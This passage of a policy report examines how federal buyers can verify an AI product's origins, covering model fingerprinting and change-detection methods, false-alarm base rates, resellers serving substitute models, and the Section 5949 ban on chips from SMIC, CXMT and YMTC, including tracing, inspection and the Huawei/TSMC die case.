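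Zhang and her co-authors tested Stemma on 98 related pairs of models and 672 unrelated ones. With the cut-off set to allow 1% false alarms, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs. That 1% is only six or seven unrelated pairs, and the team chose the cut-off using the same pairs, so the false-alarm rate on new models could be somewhat different.

They also tried the method on models with added instructions, different sampling settings, or a search tool that supplied documents. These changes are typical of products like the document assistant. The detection rate was 93.5%, again with a 1% false alarm rate.

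On the same benchmark, the optimised prompts detected only 7.1% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate, far below the rates Hu and colleagues had reported. Zhang and colleagues wanted Stemma to do well, but they give a plausible reason for its rivals' failures. Many fingerprints came from base models that received plain text, while the suspect models received the same text in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the best rival's detection rate rose from about 19% to 82%, compared with 90% for Stemma. An agency testing a hosted product may not be able to choose the format, so it should ask how a method performed on services like the one it is buying.

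A tester often has many possible ancestors to consider, and each comparison adds to the risk of a false match. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, assess all the candidates together. In one version of their method, the suspect and every candidate predict the next token of the same 100,000 unfinished sentences. The tester finds the candidate closest to the suspect, then shuffles the scores among the candidates to see how often chance would make one stand out as much. If this is rare, the tester adds the closest candidate to a list of likely ancestors, removes it from the pool and repeats the process until no remaining candidate stands out.

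At a 95% confidence level, the list should include all the true ancestors in the pool at least 95% of the time, given enough sentences. For models with two ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96% of cases and named an average of 2.1 models. This would suit FormClerk-small, which descends from both FormClerk and Larch. But the guarantee doesn't rule out models on the list that aren't ancestors, and the method can't name an ancestor that the tester left out of the pool. The 455 models in the benchmark also all had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

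Similar training data can mislead a tester who compares answers, as it did with TokenPrint. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured how often pairs of models chose the same next token. Two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same text agreed 80% of the time, while one of them agreed with its fine-tuned descendant only 77% of the time. The next-token version of Qiu and colleagues' method relies on the same kind of comparison, so an honest supplier could come under suspicion because its developer collected much the same text as DeepSeek.

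| Method | What the tester needs from the base | Reported detection | Reported false alarms | Size of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palimpsestic test | Training data in order | *p* of 10⁻⁸ or less for 25 of 29 Pythia descendants; below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 from OLMo | Fixed by the *p*-value the tester chooses | Often millions of passages |
| Optimised prompts | Weights | 81% to 98%, but 7.1% on Stemma's benchmark | Up to 1.5%, and 1% on Stemma's benchmark | About 30,000 answers |
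| Model Provenance Set | Answers from each candidate | Both ancestors found in 96% of cases | 2.1 models named on average when two were correct | 100,000 unfinished sentences |
| Stemma | Weights | 87.8% | 1% | 160 answers |

### What an alarm is worth

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, many alarms could be false, because most offers to the government probably don't contain a hidden derivative of a banned model. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 offers with a method that detects 80% of hidden derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the other offers. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how many of the 1,000 offers contain a hidden derivative.

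| Hidden derivatives among 1,000 offers | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 9.5 | 81% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 9.9 | 45% |

If there are 50, about four alarms in five are correct. If there are only ten, more than half the alarms point to innocent suppliers, although the method is exactly as accurate as before. In general, if a share *s* of offers contain a hidden derivative, the method detects a share *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of correct alarms is

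*sd* ÷ (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

Nobody knows *s* for federal purchases. The table also assumes that the agency compares each offer with only one banned model. If the agency compared each offer with ten, and the errors were independent, the second case would have about 95 false alarms.

An alarm therefore justifies an inquiry, but excluding a supplier because of one would often be unjust. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn against using Stemma's scores as the sole basis for enforcement. The agency could ask a flagged supplier to name its base model and produce its training records, or to let a government laboratory compare the weights. The laboratory would then have about 18 models to examine instead of 1,000. A second behavioural test would be cheaper but less conclusive, because training data that distorted the result of one test might distort the other.

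These figures apply to suppliers who aren't trying to evade a test. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a host determined to deceive could defeat ten published fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful to customers. As with comparisons of weights, a clean result therefore proves little about a supplier with a strong motive to hide its base, but a match is still useful. The agency may also discover a model's base by chance, as the developer who found Kimi's identifier in Cursor's traffic did.

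### Changes after the purchase

Even a correct result applies only to the model served on the day of the test, because a provider can replace a hosted model without changing its name. Changes to a model's instructions can matter too. Chauvin and colleagues recall three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

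Some sellers don't supply the model they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at low prices or in countries where the official services are unavailable. Of the 24 endpoints they checked with fingerprints, 11 failed and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Google's own service for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%.

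These resellers are not typical federal contractors, since most are run by individuals who disclose little about themselves. But the study shows that fingerprints can help test whether a service runs the model named in the contract, which is a simpler question than ancestry. The tester can put the same questions to the official service and compare the answers. The team warns that a fingerprint match doesn't prove which model is running, and that passing once doesn't guarantee what customers will get later.

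An agency can monitor for changes very cheaply if the API returns token probabilities. In Chauvin and colleagues' method, a program sends only the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server is handling other customers' requests at the same time, so the program repeats the request and averages the results. It compares the averages from two dates, then shuffles the readings between the dates to see how often chance would produce as large a difference.

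In laboratory tests, this method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two older methods the team tried. The team monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Fireworks, which hosts Kimi for Cursor, averaged 2.2 changes per endpoint per year.

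The method doesn't show why the probabilities changed. Installing new chips or updating the host's software may set off the same alarm as replacing the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative for APIs that return only text. It looks for prompts where the model gives two possible next tokens almost equal probability, because even a small change to the model can then alter how often it picks each one. The researchers used it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers and reported that it cost a thirtieth as much as earlier methods.

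The agency could take a first set of readings when it accepts the document assistant and require the contractor to announce each later change of model or host. If the readings shifted without an announcement, the agency could ask the contractor about a specific date. It could also retest the model's ancestry, which would take only another 160 answers with Stemma.

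## Can origin rules reach the chips inside AI products and services?

The contractor in Virginia chose the model for its document assistant, but it rents the servers that run the model and may never see them. Each server contains processors, memory and storage, along with many cheaper chips for jobs such as regulating power. In December 2022, Congress banned federal purchases of chips from three Chinese companies, in section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal year 2023. The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027, giving agencies and their suppliers five years to prepare.

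### Three chipmakers and two prohibitions

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM, the memory a computer uses while running, and Yangtze Memory Technologies Corp (YMTC) makes flash chips for storage. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, also covers their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors. The Secretary of Commerce or Defense can add any company with ties to the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea by publishing a determination.

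The first prohibition in Section 5949 stops agencies from buying electronic parts, products or services that "include" chips from these companies. Section 889, the earlier ban on Huawei and others, applies only if the banned part is essential to a system or is critical technology. The Section 5949 prohibition has no such test, so a server with an American AI processor could be barred because one of these companies made a power controller in it that costs a few cents.

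The second prohibition applies only to critical systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons. Agencies may not buy a product for such a system if the product "uses" another product that contains a banned chip. For example, an agency might buy a ground station with no banned chips, but could not use it in a critical system to fly a drone that has one.

The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the federal purchasing rules, published its proposed regulation on 17 February 2026, about eight weeks after Congress's deadline. The FAR Council's *Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) would apply to off-the-shelf goods and to the smallest purchases, such as a single webcam that an office manager buys on a government card. It would also cover commercial IT and telecommunications services, but not other commercial services.

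Comments closed on 20 April, and the council does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The prohibitions take effect on the statutory date even without a final rule, but suppliers don't yet know exactly what they will have to certify.

Agencies may keep equipment they already have on that date and buy spare parts for it. Commercial products and services with no alternative source get an extra year, until 23 December 2028. After that, an agency head can grant renewable waivers of up to two years if no compliant product is available at a reasonable price and the waiver would not compromise critical national security interests. Five senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense, can also grant waivers on national security grounds. Section 5949 requires the agency to report each waiver to Congress within 30 days and justify it. Section 1532, which bans DeepSeek, does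 not require this.

### A chain of certificates

A company making an offer would certify that it has conducted a "reasonable inquiry" and will not supply banned chips, except any it discloses. The inquiry goes further than the one under section 889, which covers only information the company already has. If a contractor doesn't know where its chips come from, it must require its direct suppliers to make their own inquiry and certify the result. For the document assistant, the contractor would ask the cloud company, which would ask the server maker, which would ask the makers of its memory modules and circuit boards.

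Each company in this chain may rely in good faith on its supplier's certificate unless it has reason to doubt it. No company has to open a chip or hire an auditor. A circuit board maker's mistake could therefore pass through every later certificate without anyone else doing anything wrong.

A chip's designer is the company most likely to know which foundry made it. Section 5949 requires designers that use American technology and buy from SMIC, or from a company that the government later adds to the ban, to tell their customers about the banned chips. A designer that fails to do so must pay for any repairs needed to remove them. This requirement does not cover designers that buy only from CXMT or YMTC.

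The proposal treats honest suppliers better than section 889 does. A company that discloses a banned chip in another company's product is protected from civil liability. A company that discloses one in its own product is protected only if it has made a thorough, documented effort to find and remove the chips. The agency can still give the contract to a competitor after a disclosure. A supplier that discovers or suspects a banned chip after winning a contract would have 72 hours to report it, although the statute would allow up to 60 days for critical systems.

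The council estimates that the rule would cost $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year. Reading the rule accounts for $194 million of that, because about 550,000 companies are registered to sell to the government and each would spend four hours on it. The inquiries would cost another $139 million.

The cost of replacing and redesigning products is much less certain. The council assumes that 5% of the companies making inquiries, both prime contractors and subcontractors, will find banned chips, but its figure of 2,295 companies is 5% of the 45,900 prime contractors alone. Including the 229,500 subcontractors would raise the figure to 13,770. If the council's other assumptions held, the first-year cost of replacement and redesign would then rise from about $152 million to $913 million. The 5% is itself a guess, because the council concedes that it has little information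 about how many products contain these chips.

PSC, the contractors' association, called the rule too broad in its comments and asked for a clearer standard of inquiry and a more workable reporting deadline. It also argued that domestic chip production is growing too slowly to meet the statutory date. PSC's members would bear most of the cost, which gives it a reason to object, but its warning about supply has proved fairly accurate.

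### The rush for Chinese memory

Demand from AI data centres has caused a memory shortage, which has made CXMT more attractive to American companies. In June, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026) reported that memory prices had quadrupled and that Apple was seeking the government's approval to buy from CXMT. In July, *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory* (Lee, 2026) cited industry sources who said that CXMT's shipments were booked through the end of 2027. Those orders would run out within days of the ban taking effect.

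The timing may be a coincidence, since the sources attributed the rush to easing tensions between the United States and China and to the news about Apple. But the proposal gives buyers a reason to hurry. A contractor could keep using equipment it acquired before 23 December 2027 for government work for as long as it lasted. A cloud company that filled a data centre with CXMT memory in the autumn of 2027 could serve agencies from it for years, while a competitor that bought the same servers in January 2028 could not.

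Some members of Congress want to go further. In July, they asked the Commerce Secretary to block imports of Chinese memory chips and to press allies to do the same (Shilov, 2026, *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*). An import ban would spare contractors much of the tracing, because few new products with those chips would reach them, but it would also raise prices for every buyer during a shortage.

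Wang (2026) reports in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* that CXMT is suing the Pentagon to overturn its designation as a Chinese military company. Winning the suit would not lift the procurement ban, because Congress named CXMT directly in section 5949.

The council's security argument is that someone could insert a backdoor or malicious firmware while a chip is being made. This is a more obvious danger in a processor, which runs programs, than in a memory chip, which mostly stores what other chips send it. The argument about dependence is stronger for memory, since Beijing could restrict exports during a crisis. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, an analysis for CSIS, Williams (2026) says American companies have to weigh their short-term need for chips against longer-term considerations. A ban on government purchases leaves most of that choice to the companies, because a laptop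 maker can keep CXMT memory in the models it sells to other customers.

### Ascend processors, cloud services and trained models

Section 5949 bans products that incorporate a chip that SMIC "designed, produced, or provided". That includes Huawei's Ascend processors, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, if SMIC made the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The section doesn't name Huawei, so an Ascend processor with a die from another foundry is banned only if it contains some other part from a named company, such as CXMT memory, or if the government adds Huawei to the list.

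An American agency is more likely to encounter a banned chip in the memory, storage or power supply of an American-brand server than in an Ascend server, which it is unlikely to buy. It usually rents the American-brand server through a cloud service.

A cloud company could argue that the ban doesn't apply to its service because the service uses banned chips but doesn't include them. The first prohibition covers services that "include" banned chips, and the company could say that a service isn't a physical object that can contain a chip. Congress put the verb "use" only in the second prohibition, which concerns parts and products.

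The proposed regulation supports a broader reading. It defines an electronic service as any service that uses electronic products, and the council says it had to exempt ordinary commercial services because the ban would otherwise affect hotel stays. A hotel doesn't sell its guests any chips, so the council must think that a service can "include" the chips in the equipment used to provide it. The exception for equipment that a contractor already owns would also be largely unnecessary if the rule didn't cover the contractor's own equipment. The council kept IT services within the ban, so it very probably covers a cloud service that runs on newly acquired servers with CXMT memory. A court could still read the statute more narrowly than the council does.

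Lawyers had wondered since 2022 whether the ban would extend to equipment that contractors use for their own purposes, as part of section 889 does. JD Supra's *FY 2023 NDAA Muddies the Water* notes that the statute bans only sales to the government, but that the joint explanatory statement indicated Congress wanted to cover contractors' use as well. The council's proposal would exempt electronic services incidental to a contract, such as the contractor's payroll. The contractor in Virginia could therefore run its payroll on a computer with CXMT memory. It is less clear whether an engineer could write custom software for an agency on the same computer, because writing the software is the service the agency is buying.

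The case is different if banned chips were used only to train the model. Suppose the foreign laboratory trained Larch, the assistant's base model, on Ascend processors with SMIC dies and then published the weights, and the contractor runs them on servers with no banned chips. The weights file contains no semiconductor, and the training processors are still in the laboratory's data centre.

The definition of a banned product also covers "a service that utilizes such a product", but it seems strained to argue that training a model on banned chips is such a service and that the model includes it. The laboratory finished training before it published the file, and the agency never bought the training. The same reasoning would ban any report typed on a computer with CXMT memory. If Congress had wanted to cover things made with banned chips, it would surely have said so, because the category is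 enormous.

The answer changes if the agency pays for the training. If the agency hired the contractor in 2028 to fine-tune a model on the agency's files, and the contractor used new servers with banned chips, the fine-tuning would be an electronic service supplied to the government. The answer also changes if the contractor sent the agency's questions to the laboratory's API and the laboratory answered them on Ascend processors, because the assistant would then include a service that relies on banned chips. The table gives the most likely reading of each case under the proposal.

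| What the agency buys after 23 December 2027 | Covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A server with an Ascend processor whose die SMIC made | Yes | The product contains SMIC's chip |
| A server with an American processor and CXMT memory | Yes | The memory need not be essential |
| A cloud service on servers acquired in 2028 with CXMT memory | Very probably | The council treats the equipment behind a service as part of it |
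| A cloud service on servers acquired in 2026 with CXMT memory | Exempt, though the contractor must disclose or report known chips | The exception for existing equipment |
| A model that a laboratory trained on Ascend processors and published | Probably not | The file contains no chip |
| Custom fine-tuning on new servers with banned chips | Probably | The agency is buying the service that uses them |

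### What a buyer can check

The ban depends on who made the chips, but the name on a part is often that of a different company. A memory module may carry the brand of a company that bought the chips and soldered them to a board, and a processor usually carries the name of its designer, which may own no factory. The table shows where this matters in an AI server.

| Part | Name a buyer usually sees | What the ban depends on | A first check |
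|---|---|---|---|
| AI processor | The designer | The designer and the foundry that made the die | The designer's production records |
| Memory module | The module or server maker | Who made the memory chips on it | Identity codes stored on the module |
| Storage drive | The drive maker | Who made the flash chips inside | The drive maker's parts list |
| Power controller | Often just a part number | The designer and the foundry | A question to the chip's designer |

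An HBOM (hardware bill of materials) could record the true maker of each part. In September 2023 a CISA task force published a voluntary HBOM framework. It gives suppliers a common way to name components and their attributes, and suggests what information to include for different purposes, such as checking compliance or judging the risk of a shortage. With an HBOM for each server, an agency could search for CXMT as it would search an SBOM for Log4j.

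The FAR Council considered requiring hardware bills of materials (HBOMs) but decided against it "at this time" because the electronics industry makes little use of them and they would add to the cost. In section 5949, Congress told the Commerce Department to develop a way to trace chips from design to disposal, and to require records of where the chips in government systems were designed and made. The proposed regulation implements other parts of the section but contains no such requirement. The G7's list for AI products includes only a link to an HBOM, if one exists, so most agencies will have no HBOM to search.

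An HBOM would also have the usual weakness of a supplier's own list. Invoices are somewhat better evidence, because the seller and buyer each keep a copy and the payment leaves a bank record. An investigator could use them to trace a batch of memory chips from the server maker to the module maker and then to CXMT. Tracing is harder if a broker has mixed chips from several sources, which buyers may be more willing to tolerate in a shortage.

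Software can do some of the checking for memory. A standard memory module has a small chip that stores codes for the module's maker and the maker of its memory chips. An administrator can read these codes across a whole data centre without opening a server. The module's maker writes the codes, so a dishonest maker could enter another company's code, but the check should catch most honest mistakes at almost no cost.

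Hardware attestation can provide strong evidence of who designed an AI processor, but it doesn't normally show which foundry made the die. If a signature made with the key inside the processor matches the designer's certificate, the processor is very likely the designer's product and not a relabelled copy. The designer could add the foundry to the certificate or look up the processor's serial number, but the agency would then be relying on the designer's records, which for an Ascend processor would be Huawei's. Ordinary memory chips and power controllers generally have no such key.

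Chipmakers have resisted proposals to build more checks into their products. The Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop exported AI chips from being diverted, would require mechanisms to verify their location. According to DQI's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*, the industry's association opposes "blanket mandates" for mechanisms it calls untested and potentially infeasible. This objection is weaker for identity keys, which companies already sell. A location check wouldn't show a buyer which factory made the chip either.

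The only way to identify the foundry without trusting a supplier is to open the chip. A laboratory removes the package, often with acid, and photographs the die under a microscope. Markings on the die may name the designer. To identify the foundry, an analyst cuts through the die, which destroys the chip, then measures its layers and transistors with an electron microscope and compares them with those in chips from known factories.

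An agency can therefore examine only a sample, and the size it needs depends on how common the banned chips are. If a share *s* of the processors in a large delivery have SMIC dies, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)*ⁿ*.

If half the processors in a delivery are banned, inspecting five gives a 97% chance of finding one. If only one in a hundred is banned, the laboratory would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance. Inspection therefore works well for finding out which foundry a designer normally uses, but it is an expensive way to find a few banned chips among permitted ones.

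The Box Commons' *Comment on FAR Semiconductor Prohibition (Case 2023-008)* (2026) argues that suppliers' certificates are not enough for AI hardware, because one processor may pass through several countries on its way from design to server. It adds that a cloud company may change its hardware during a contract. It proposes optional outside assessments, after which the government would presume that a contractor had made a reasonable inquiry. The Box Commons is developing standards for such assessments, so it would benefit from the plan. The comment doesn't explain how an assessor would establish which foundry made a die. An assessor who only reviewed paperwork would add little evidence beyond the suppliers' certificates.

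### Huawei's processor and TSMC's die

In October 2024, news organisations reported that TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart, had found a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. This was a surprise because TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with American export rules, and many analysts had assumed that SMIC made the processor.

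TechInsights told TSMC about the chip in Huawei's processor, and TSMC told the US Commerce Department. TSMC then stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding that the chip matched one it had made for Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on its export blacklist in January 2025.

The processor had Huawei's name on the outside, while TSMC's records linked the die to Sophgo. Neither the label nor TSMC's order book was enough to show that TSMC had made the die in a Huawei processor. A laboratory had to dismantle a processor to establish that, and by then TSMC had already made and shipped the dies.

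The case also shows that an origin rule can produce odd results. Section 5949 would ban a 910B with an SMIC die, but it would allow one with a TSMC die unless something else in that chip came from a named company. A buyer could not tell the two apart from the outside, and they would do nearly the same work. The foundry matters a great deal if the worry is that SMIC could have altered the die during production, but it hardly matters if the worry is that Huawei could have designed a backdoor into the processor.

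The Commerce Department responded by giving foundries more responsibility. Since January 2025, its export rules have presumed that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the foundry can show otherwise or the government trusts the designer. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome this presumption when they work for other designers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

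This approach puts the duty on a company that handles the chip itself and has a lot to lose from American penalties. It works for chips that TSMC might unknowingly make for Huawei. It would do little to help agencies find chips from SMIC, as section 5949 requires, because SMIC is already under American restrictions and has no reason to help them avoid its products.

### Cameras, drones and vehicles

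The same rule is harder to apply to small AI products. A security camera that recognises faces, a drone that follows a moving target and a car that detects pedestrians all run models on chips inside the device. When section 5949 passed, Holland & Knight (2022) warned that mobile phones, networking equipment and car parts already contained chips from the three companies or their affiliates.

Data-centre processors come from a few designers, cost thousands of dollars each and need the most advanced factories. An investigator who learned which foundries Nvidia uses would know a lot about most of the AI processors in American data centres. Cameras and drones use chips from many more designers, often made with older methods that SMIC and many other foundries can use. In these devices, the processor that runs the model may share a die with the parts that handle video and radio signals, so a parts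 list may not describe it as an AI chip.

A manufacturer can change the chips in a product without changing the product's name. If one power controller runs out, a factory may fit another with the same function, so two cameras of the same model could contain chips from different foundries. A small seller that resells finished cameras under its own logo may never hear about the change. It would have to ask the factory for a certificate, and the factory might not make one American customer a priority.

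Inspection costs too much for most of these products. A laboratory can take apart one $30,000 processor and apply the result to thousands like it. The same work on a $60 camera would cost far more than the camera, and the result might not hold for the next batch. Attestation also helps less, because many cheap chips have no secure key and some devices never connect to a network that could check one.

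Yet the proposal would apply the same rule to the $60 camera and the data-centre processor, unless the camera was for a critical system, in which case the rule would be stricter. The council says it included small purchases because agencies buy many mission-critical products that way. That may be true, but an official who buys one camera has no practical way to question the seller's certificate. The Commerce Department is considering a public list of companies that have certified their products, and this would probably help small buyers more than any laboratory could.

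### China's limits on foreign chips

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

The instruction is stricter than section 5949 about existing equipment, since the American law lets agencies keep chips already in place. But it covers fewer kinds of chip, applying to AI processors and apparently not to the memory and power controllers around them. That makes it much easier to enforce. An official who visits a half-built data centre can recognise racks of Nvidia processors and see their cost in the project's budget, while an American official has to find SMIC's and CXMT's chips inside products that carry other companies' names.

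In June 2026, China also barred government purchases of products from 46 American companies but exempted US-invested firms operating in China, according to *China bars govt purchases of products from 46 US firms* (Hsiao, 2026). The exemption suggests that Beijing wanted to pressure particular companies while keeping foreign investment, and a list of company names is enough to do that.

The instruction on data centres needs a definition of a domestic chip, and some chips are hard to classify. For example, a Huawei processor with a TSMC die is Chinese by design and brand, but its most important part was made in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as Chinese territory.
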